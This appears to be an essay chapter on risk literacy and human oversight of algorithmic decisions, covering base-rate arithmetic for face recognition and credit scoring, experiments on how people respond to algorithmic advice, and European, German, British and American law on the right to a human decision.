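In a randomised trial published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and their colleague showed people advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one clearly more effective than the other. When the advertisements included a fact box, 68% of people said they would choose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual small print. The choice was hypothetical and made without a doctor's advice. Cancer World's *The trouble with health statistics* describes an experiment in which Odette Wegwarth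 and her colleagues tested what happens when a doctor's advice conflicts with the evidence on cancer screening. Simple evidence-based information halved the influence of the doctor's unsound recommendation. That is a substantial effect, but the bad advice still influenced people who had the facts.

Sometimes better understanding ought to leave a decision unchanged. Suppose a woman thinks that missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as having a needless biopsy. By the rule for the bail judge's threshold, she should have the biopsy if her risk of cancer is above 1/50, or 2%. She should therefore have it whether she thinks her risk is 9% or 90%, but which figure she believes matters a great deal to how she spends the week before the biopsy and whether she makes plans as if she were almost certainly ill. A trial that counted only biopsies would show no effect from the training.

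### Teaching people or steering them

Researchers such as Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff call training and fact boxes "boosts", because they are meant to improve people's ability to decide for themselves. A nudge is meant to change what people choose, whether or not it improves their understanding of the choice. A health service that wants more women to attend screening can nudge them by sending a letter with an appointment already booked. If it sends a fact box instead, fewer women may come.

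The better method depends partly on how much people agree about the goal. Almost everyone who forgets to renew a prescription wants a reminder. But in breast cancer screening, one woman may accept many false alarms for a 1-in-1,000 chance of avoiding death from the disease, while another may not. An official who books a woman's screening appointment has partly made that trade-off for her. Gigerenzer's argument against nudging is strongest in such cases.

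Nudges, however, work on people who are tired, busy or bad with numbers, while a boost takes time and may mainly help those who are already numerate. The two can also be hard to tell apart, because whoever designs a fact box chooses which results it shows and in what order. According to the title of a 2022 paper listed in the Harding Center for Risk Literacy's *Scientific Publications*, fact boxes may contribute to a more positive view of COVID-19 vaccination. If so, the boxes moved opinion in the direction health officials wanted. Unlike a default appointment, though, a fact box gives readers numbers they can check and use to reach the opposite decision.

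### Face recognition at Berlin Südkreuz

The mammogram arithmetic applies to any system that picks out a few people from a crowd. In 2017 and 2018 the German Federal Police tested automatic face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station, with volunteers in the role of wanted persons. According to the official results, the system recognised about 80% of the volunteers and raised a false alarm for about 0.1% of other passengers. A traveller who hears the second figure may wrongly conclude that anyone the system picks out is 99.9% certain to be a wanted person.

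Assume that 100,000 passengers pass the cameras in a day and that ten of them are on a police list. The system recognises eight of the ten. It also raises an alarm for 0.1% of the remaining 99,990, or about 100 people. So eight of 108 alarms are correct, about 7%, which is slightly less than for a positive mammogram. The table shows how much this percentage depends on the number of listed people who use the station.

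| People on the list among 100,000 passengers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 100 | 62% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 1% |

The first row resembles a day of the trial on which 200 volunteers came through the station. Most alarms would be correct, and observers would think the system worked well. The same system would disappoint the police once they used it to look for real suspects, who are much rarer than the volunteers were.

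Recognising more suspects would not help much. If the cameras caught all ten, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 7% to 9%. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01% instead, the share would rise to 44%. A lower false-alarm rate is also why 30% of the women called back in the Swedish trial had cancer, compared with 9% in the textbook problem. The trial's radiologists wrongly called back only about 1.5% of healthy women, while the textbook assumes 9%.

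Whether 100 false alarms a day are too many depends on what the police do next. If an officer dismisses each one after glancing at two photographs, finding eight suspects may be well worth an hour of his time. If officers stop and search everyone the system flags, they will stop about 36,500 innocent people a year at one station. Citizens can use these counts to see what each policy would involve, though the counts alone don't determine which policy is right.

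### What people expect of risk scores

In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed 3,086 people, representative of the German population, to find out how well the public judges the errors of such systems. They asked respondents to imagine 100 insolvent people and estimate how many Schufa, a German credit agency, would wrongly rate as solvent. They also asked how many such mistakes would be acceptable, and posed similar questions about COMPAS, the program from the Loomis case.

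Rebitschek and colleagues converted each person's answers into an AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5. By their simplified method, expecting 20 errors of each kind in every 100 people corresponds to an AUC of 0.80. COMPAS has an AUC of 0.68, and 61% of respondents thought it was clearly more accurate than that. For the Schufa credit score, 45.5% overestimated the accuracy and 33% underestimated it. The average estimate was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 that Schufa reports for its score. They conclude that most people underestimate the errors of both algorithms, but their figures support this only for COMPAS.

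People with a college education were more likely to expect too much of algorithms. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest this may be because they see more marketing and media stories about AI. People with less schooling and lower incomes were more likely to expect too little. A general education evidently doesn't teach people how often algorithms fail. Respondents expected human experts to make about as many mistakes as algorithms. They would accept only about 5 to 7 errors in 100 from algorithms, far fewer than they thought algorithms made.

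People can't tell what a bad score means from error rates alone, because that also depends on the base rate. In Germany about 2.1% of consumers default within a year, while 30.6% of the offenders in one study of COMPAS reoffended. The table shows the results of applying the credit score and COMPAS to 1,000 people, on the assumption that each algorithm makes its two kinds of error at the same rate, which gives error rates of 19% for the credit score and 32% for COMPAS.

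| Per 1,000 people | Credit score | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Will default or reoffend | 21 | 306 |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 17 | 208 |
| Wrongly flagged | 186 | 222 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 48% |

The credit score is the more accurate algorithm, but a flag from it is much less likely to be right. A lender who rejected everyone it flagged would turn away 186 good customers to avoid 17 bad ones. (A real lender can choose a stricter cut-off that flags fewer people and misses more defaulters.)

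Respondents may not have realised what their standards implied. On average, they would accept a credit score that wrongly flagged 58 of the 979 people who would repay and missed one of the 21 who wouldn't. Such a score would be far better than the real one, but 58 of the 78 people it flagged would still have repaid. Respondents also tolerated false alarms more than missed defaulters, although nearly all of them would repay and so could be harmed only by false alarms. The survey asked about each kind of error separately, so we can't tell whether seeing the counts together would have changed their minds.

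Some researchers hope that simpler algorithms will make errors easier to foresee. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Participants saw a ranked feed and then guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would put higher. They were accurate when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it as they would themselves, even if a large language model did the ranking. When one of those conditions failed, they did little better than chance, even if the algorithm only counted words. Short rules such as the three-question tree for heart attacks may therefore be clear partly because their questions are familiar, not just because they are short. But predicting a score is different from knowing how often it is wrong. A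 judge may foresee that a young defendant will get a high score without knowing how many defendants with high scores come back to court.

### Admissions officers and two rival scores

Even an honestly reported score depends partly on modelling choices that have nothing to do with the person. Equally accurate models in a Rashomon set can give the same person different scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, used two such models in an experiment at a selective American university. They trained one model on a single year of past admissions decisions and the other on two years, then turned each model's predictions of who would be admitted into scores from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly selected which model's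 score the admissions officers saw.

Applicants benefited little, if at all, when admissions officers saw the higher of the two scores. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects of more than about one percentage point. But where only 4% get in, one extra point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

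The officers never saw how uncertain the models were. They got a single score and did not know which model had produced it, so the experiment doesn't show how experts respond to a range or a warning. It also doesn't show that the officers understood the scores well. They may have sensibly ignored small differences, or paid little attention to any score because they had essays and recommendation letters to read. Lee and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their design. To study risk literacy in this setting, a university could show some officers both scores and others only one, and see whether the first group looked more closely at applicants on whom the models disagreed.

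### When an answer is always available

A person who understands risks also needs to recognise when she doesn't know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI. The researchers had chosen a model and questions for which its answers were nearly always wrong.

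In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In later experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The table shows outcomes per 100 questions for one of these experiments, which had 843 participants.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
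|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI, no payment | 2 | 11 | 87 |
| No AI, payment | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI, payment | 8 | 16 | 76 |

People with the AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some must have given up an answer they would have got right by themselves. People with the AI were also much more confident. In another of the experiments, their average confidence without payment was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without the AI.

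With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. Over 100 questions, people without the AI lost 50 cents, and people with it lost six dollars. Payment did make people consult the AI less often and get more answers right, so they could resist its advice when they had a reason to. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically. People who saw it declined to answer 1% of the questions without payment and 7% with payment, compared with 35% and 39% for people who had no AI.

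Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating the task to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone whose AI has usually given her right answers can reasonably expect another. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same trust would have left people much better informed than they were on their own. The paper doesn't test how often people decline when the advice is usually correct. The participants didn't know the base rate of correct answers for this kind of question. AI models learn largely from text, and few people write down the colour of a cartoon turtle, so an answer about one deserves less trust than an answer about the film's director. Newer models often got the easier questions right, but all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest.

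Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people when AI fails would make them more willing to say "I don't know". The other evidence on risk literacy and algorithms has a similar gap. Gigerenzer's training improved gynaecologists' answers to a written problem, and the experiments on credit scores, admissions and film questions measured how untrained people respond to algorithms. None of these studies taught people to read risks and then checked whether they followed good advice and rejected bad advice more often. A direct test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of doctors or caseworkers, give everyone a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, and run for longer than a few weeks.

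Counts might correct a damaging mistake, the American radiologists' double counting of evidence from the same X-ray. The doctor who put the risk at 60% and then saw the AI's 40% might be shown counts from 100 earlier X-rays that looked just as suspicious to her. Sixty of those patients were ill and 40 were healthy. The AI gave a figure of about 40% to 15 of the ill patients and 20 of the healthy ones. So 15 of those 35 patients, or 43%, were ill, and she can see at once that the AI's figure should make her more doubtful that her patient is ill. To draw up these counts, a hospital would have to record the doctors' own estimates before they saw the AI's. It would then have to test whether doctors make better decisions with the counts than with only the percentage.

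## Credit scores and the legal right to a human decision

A woman refused a bank loan may know that most people with her credit score would have repaid. That gives her a good argument, but she still needs someone with the power to act on it. European law entitles her to such a person in some circumstances. The best-known dispute about this right involves Schufa, the private credit bureau whose error rates Rebitschek and colleagues asked Germans to guess. Schufa holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

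### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

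The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, because a credit bureau can say that it only supplies a number and a bank can say that its own staff decide. This problem arose in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, who then asked Schufa what data it held about her. Schufa disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order Schufa to reveal more. OQ sued, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

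The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score plays the determining role even when the bank formally makes the decision. The Court was also concerned that applicants would otherwise get no explanation, because the bureau would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made and the bank generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

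This test depends on what happens in practice. Suppose a bank employee reviews 100 applicants with low scores and refuses 98 of them. The score has in effect made the decision. If she instead looks at their incomes and approves 40, the score has much less influence. The Court set no percentage, but under its reasoning, a bank's record of how often staff depart from the score is evidence of whether a human is really deciding.

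The ruling did not ban credit scores. The Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided an exemption, according to the law firm Michalsons. The judges there already had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how firms used scores, not how bureaus produced them.

### What counts as an explanation

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the bureau had used the personal data to reach that result. Few people could understand a complicated formula, so providing one would not be enough, but the bureau might satisfy the requirement by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bureau that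 claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Suppose a lender requires 500 points and an applicant has 480, partly because she opened her bank account only two years ago. If the bureau tells her that a ten-year-old account would have earned her another 30 points, she knows why she failed and can check the date. She still doesn't know whether people with new accounts default more often. This kind of explanation helps her find a mistake in her own record, but she would need evidence about many other borrowers to challenge the rule.

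### Germany's new law and Schufa's new score

Germany has since added a section on scoring, § 37a, to its federal data protection law through a consumer credit act, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). From 20 November 2026, the section exempts credit bureaus and lenders from Article 22 if they meet several conditions. The old provision may have failed to provide this exemption.

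One condition is that nobody may calculate such a score from a person's age, sex, name, address, use of social networks or payments into and out of bank accounts, or from especially sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The old law allowed addresses as long as they were not the only data. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report explaining the change, describes that limit as easy to get round and too weak against discrimination. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, had objected that the draft's complete ban on address and account data would endanger fraud prevention and work against consumers' interests. The committee replied that checking addresses for fraud falls outside the new section. It did not rule out that scores will become less accurate. A person with a short credit history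 but a steady salary might well have gained from letting a bureau see her account.

The other conditions concern the rights of the person being scored. On request, a bureau must tell her which data and criteria it used, which of them counted most, who received the score and how informative it is. She can contest a decision based on the score, state her case and have a human decide. If the score leads a lender to refuse her a consumer loan, she has similar rights against the lender, which must tell her about them at the time.

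The committee suggests reporting the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, to meet the duty to say how informative a score is. Schufa reported an AUC of 0.81 for its earlier score, so the coefficient would be 0.62. Few applicants will know how to interpret that figure, and it leaves out the base rate. If 2.1% of people default, as in the earlier example, about 8% of the score's flags are correct. If 20% defaulted, about 52% would be correct at the same error rates, and the Gini coefficient would be unchanged. An applicant would learn much more from a count of how many people with her score had repaid.

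The committee report also estimates how often people will use the right to a human decision. It assumes eight million requests for information a year, of which 5% reveal something negative, and that 5% of the people concerned then object. That makes 20,000 objections a year. The report allows 15 minutes for each, including collecting the data and writing a reply. The total is 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees for the whole country, at a cost of €170,000. These are rough cost estimates and do not limit how long a reviewer may take, but a reviewer who has 15 minutes will have little time to investigate anything that is not already in the file.

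No one can say whether 20,000 objections would be too few. When members of parliament asked how many credit bureau entries are wrong, the government answered that it had no findings on this (Bundesregierung, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*, 2026).

Schufa changed its score in March 2026, before the new law took effect. The old score used about 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*. The new one adds up points for twelve, and Schufa says these do not include age, origin, sex or name, according to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026). People can now calculate their own score (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). They also see the same score as companies. Previously, consumers received a "basic score" that Schufa did not show to businesses, according to BIIA, an association of information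 firms. Schufa calls the new version the world's first completely transparent credit score.

Schufa's replacement of a complex secret formula with a tally much like Burgess's is an excellent example for Gigerenzer's argument. But vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, has collected complaints from people whose rating fell from excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient" although nothing in their finances had changed. The complaints show that a person can understand how a score is calculated and still find it unjust, but not how common such drops are, because people whose rating rose had no reason to write in. If Schufa published the error rates of the old and new scores for the same borrowers, we could see how much accuracy, if any, the simpler version has lost.

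### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for people who build and use "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A warning about that bias would not have helped the radiologists who counted the same evidence twice.

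Article 14 sets a stricter rule for face recognition and similar systems that identify people at a distance. In general, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities. At a station like Berlin Südkreuz, with about 108 alarms a day, this would mean 216 checks a day. This is a sensible use of human judgement, because people can compare two photographs without knowing how the software works.

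Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required firms that provide or use AI to make sure, as far as they can, that their staff know enough about it for the work they do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a softer rule, under which it and national governments would encourage such training. Neither version defines how much knowledge is enough. A bank could meet the duty with an online course, without checking whether its loan officers catch more wrong scores after taking it.

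The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

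These duties may not apply to Schufa's new score. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and a list of twelve criteria that anyone can add up on paper may not qualify. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to simple tallies as well as neural networks, which makes sense because a bank's refusal does the applicant the same harm in both cases.

### Britain, Wisconsin and California

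Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms may now generally automate significant decisions unless the decisions use especially sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision, listen to objections and provide a human reviewer on request. In principle this reverses the EU rule, which forbids such decisions unless an exception applies. The practical difference is smaller for credit scores, because Germany's new law also permits the automated decision and relies on the person to object. Germany is stricter mainly about which data a score may use.

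American courts have approached the question through the right to a fair hearing. When Eric Loomis challenged the use of his COMPAS score in sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons for the sentence. Every report with a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, that it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that the score describes groups, not individuals. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

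The Wisconsin court accepted the judge's statement that the score had not decided the sentence. The Court of Justice, in the Schufa case, relied on findings about what banks usually do. The European approach better protects people from decision-makers who simply approve whatever the score recommends, but it would not necessarily have helped Loomis. Judges often depart from risk scores, so a court that examined their habits might well have found that the scores do not determine sentences, and Loomis would still not have learned how the program had scored him.

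CBS News reported in September 2026 that California had banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The effect of such a ban, like that of Article 22, depends on what counts as a human decision. Suppose software lists 50 warehouse workers for dismissal and a manager has an hour to approve the list, which gives her 72 seconds per worker. If she approves all 50, the workers can name a person in their complaint, but they probably haven't had a real second opinion.

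### Why a person might deserve the last word

Defenders of human authority often start with accountability. A judge can be questioned, reversed on appeal or removed from office, whereas a formula can't be held accountable. But the company that sells the formula and the agency that buys it can both be held responsible, so the argument shows that some identifiable person or institution must answer for a decision, not that a person must look at each case.

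Manchanda and colleagues found that Houston's magistrates follow short rules, but they still want humans involved to provide what they call recourse, meaning that someone can act when the algorithm is wrong, a case has extenuating circumstances, or a sound rule is applied to bad data. This argument is strong because it doesn't require people to predict better than algorithms. A clerk who can see that Schufa has confused two people with the same name needs no skill in predicting defaults. However, the argument supports a right of appeal more than it supports a human decision in every case.

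People may also be owed reasons. If a bank refuses someone a loan without explanation, she cannot correct a mistake or plan for a better result next year. This objection applies to secret algorithms and unexplained human judgements alike, so a human decision-maker has no automatic advantage. An applicant can add up Schufa's points herself, but she has nothing to check if a loan officer refuses her on a general impression.

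A hearing may also matter when it will not change the outcome. Someone who faces prison or the loss of a child may still want the person responsible to listen to her. Many people would consider it disrespectful to be sentenced by a computer, however accurate it was. Accuracy studies can't refute that view, but it is much weaker when less is at stake, as with a phone contract costing €10 a month.

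The most practical argument concerns unusual cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges can consider facts missing from the database, such as a defendant's remorse, but can also be swayed by irrelevant things, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner in court. A judge who is free to consider those additional facts is also exposed to irrelevant influences, and she may not be able to tell which has affected her decision.

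### Why a person might do harm

The main argument against human authority is that it makes decisions less accurate. About 90% of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they could overrule. If the same holds elsewhere, people who exercise a right to a human decision will often get a worse decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq concludes that people would be better served by a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". An applicant who had to choose before knowing whether her case was unusual might reasonably prefer that too.

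Human decisions are also inconsistent. Lawyers have long argued about whether to use clear, predictable rules or standards, such as "reasonable" or "in the interests of justice", which let a judge fit the decision to the case. Manchanda and colleagues treat the dispute over algorithms as part of this debate. In their data, the share of decisions that no good simple rule could explain ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates. A strict rule would be unfair to defendants if the magistrate with 33% is responding to real differences between them, but it would help them if he is only being erratic. The researchers checked the paperwork for only a sample of these decisions, and it pointed to errors and gaps in the data.

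Finally, the person in charge may be there mainly to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, a human operator with little real control protects the company that designed the system. The manager with 72 seconds for each dismissal is in this position. If she wrongly approves one, her employer can say that a human made the mistake.

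### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who researches technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, raised several of these worries in a critique of the laws themselves. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful.

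Green argues that the policies share two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they intervene. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should have rejected, by offering a safeguard that doesn't work. An agency can admit that its tool is inaccurate or biased and reply that an official always makes the final decision. If things go wrong, the blame falls on that official instead of the agency or the vendor.

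He proposes to move the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all for the decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to produce evidence that people can provide it effectively. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse permission. Before giving caseworkers a risk score and telling them to use their judgement, a county would have to run something like the trials in Wisconsin or the experiment on child-protection hotlines.

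One could reply that Green is too pessimistic about human ability. The Allegheny County staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, and some bail judges seemed to add useful information. This is a reason to qualify his first claim, but his proposal still stands because it would allow human oversight where an agency has shown that it works.

Institutions can fail at oversight, just as individuals can. Officials who want a new system will write the justification for it, and a busy council may approve it with as little scrutiny as a tired clerk gives a credit score. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), therefore suggests borrowing safeguards from democratic government, such as limited terms for overseers, group decisions and a duty to give reasons. These safeguards could make oversight by individuals or institutions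 more reliable, though they would slow it down.

Green's plan also does little for a woman whose record contains an error. A public review can establish that a credit score is 81% accurate, but it can't reveal that the bureau has attached another woman's unpaid bill to her file, so she needs a person who can look at the file. Green meant the plan for governments, and no public body votes on whether a bank may use a score, though the German parliament did something similar when it decided which data every score must leave out.

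### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Human involvement failed badly in the Netherlands recently, where for more than a decade the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits. It demanded large repayments, often for small mistakes such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. A family that had received €10,000 and failed to pay €300 of its own share might have to return all €10,000. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

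From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Formally, the officials made the decisions, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no information about why the model had given a high score. They could see that the model had flagged a family as suspicious and could only search the file for something to justify the suspicion. In a file with dozens of forms, they had a good chance of finding a small mistake.

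Many parents appealed, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court supported the tax authority's view that the law required full repayment. The people who heard the appeals were independent and highly trained, and they had time to consider each case. They still upheld the repayments because they applied the same harsh rule. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

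The affair supports Green's claim that involving an official can make a bad system look fair. It is weaker evidence against algorithms themselves. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents, without using a score, because they used the same childminding agency, and the demand for full repayment came from people's reading of a statute. An accurate model with no information about nationality would have selected different families, but the tax authority would still have ruined those it caught making a small mistake.

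### Three places for human judgement

An institution can have a person decide each case, let people appeal to a human, or have people set the rule and check its results. The survey on algorithmic errors has a credit example that shows how these differ, in which the score flags 203 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 17 would default and 186 would repay. Suppose the lender refuses everyone flagged, a human review takes 15 minutes, and 5% of refused applicants object, as the Bundestag's committee assumed.

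| | Files a person reads | Hours | Wrongly refused applicants who get a human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides each case | 1,000 | 250 | all 186 |
| A human hears appeals | 10 | 2.5 | about 9 |
| Humans set and audit the rule | none routinely | depends on the audit | none |

A loan officer who reads every file could in principle correct all 186 mistakes, but she would also make new ones among the 797 applicants the score had approved, and another officer would make different ones. Human review of every file is hard to defend for a phone contract. It is easiest to defend where the decision is serious, the records often lack facts that matter, and the person affected has a strong claim to a hearing, as in criminal sentencing.

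Appeals take far less staff time and focus it on people who think something has gone wrong. But even a perfect reviewer would help only about nine of the 186. People with time, confidence and good German are more likely to appeal, and they are not necessarily the ones who were wrongly scored. The lender could instead have staff review all 203 refusals without waiting for appeals, which would take about 51 hours. Reviewers also need the power to question the rule. Without it, they can correct a wrong entry but, like the Dutch courts, will turn away people harmed by a bad rule that was applied as intended.

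Auditors can correct mistakes that affect many people at once. In this example, a reviewer who approved every refused applicant would be right 92% of the time, so the cut-off is probably too strict. Refusing the whole group makes sense only if the lender loses more than about 11 times as much on a default as it earns from a customer who repays. An auditor who compared those amounts could move the cut-off and help most of the 186 without reading any files. But she would miss an error in one person's file, such as another woman's unpaid bill in an applicant's record.

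Appeals and audits can make up for each other's weaknesses. Because of the selective labels problem, a lender normally never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless they win an appeal. If most successful appellants repay, the lender has reason to suspect that its rule is too strict, although people who win appeals are probably safer than others with the same score. It could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

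To learn from appeals, someone has to keep records of the scores, the reasons for each reversal and later repayments together for several years. Germany's new law requires bureaus to keep the information behind a score for only one year. According to the committee report, they may use data stored under this duty only to answer requests for an explanation, so an auditor checking whether the score is fair will have to get data elsewhere.
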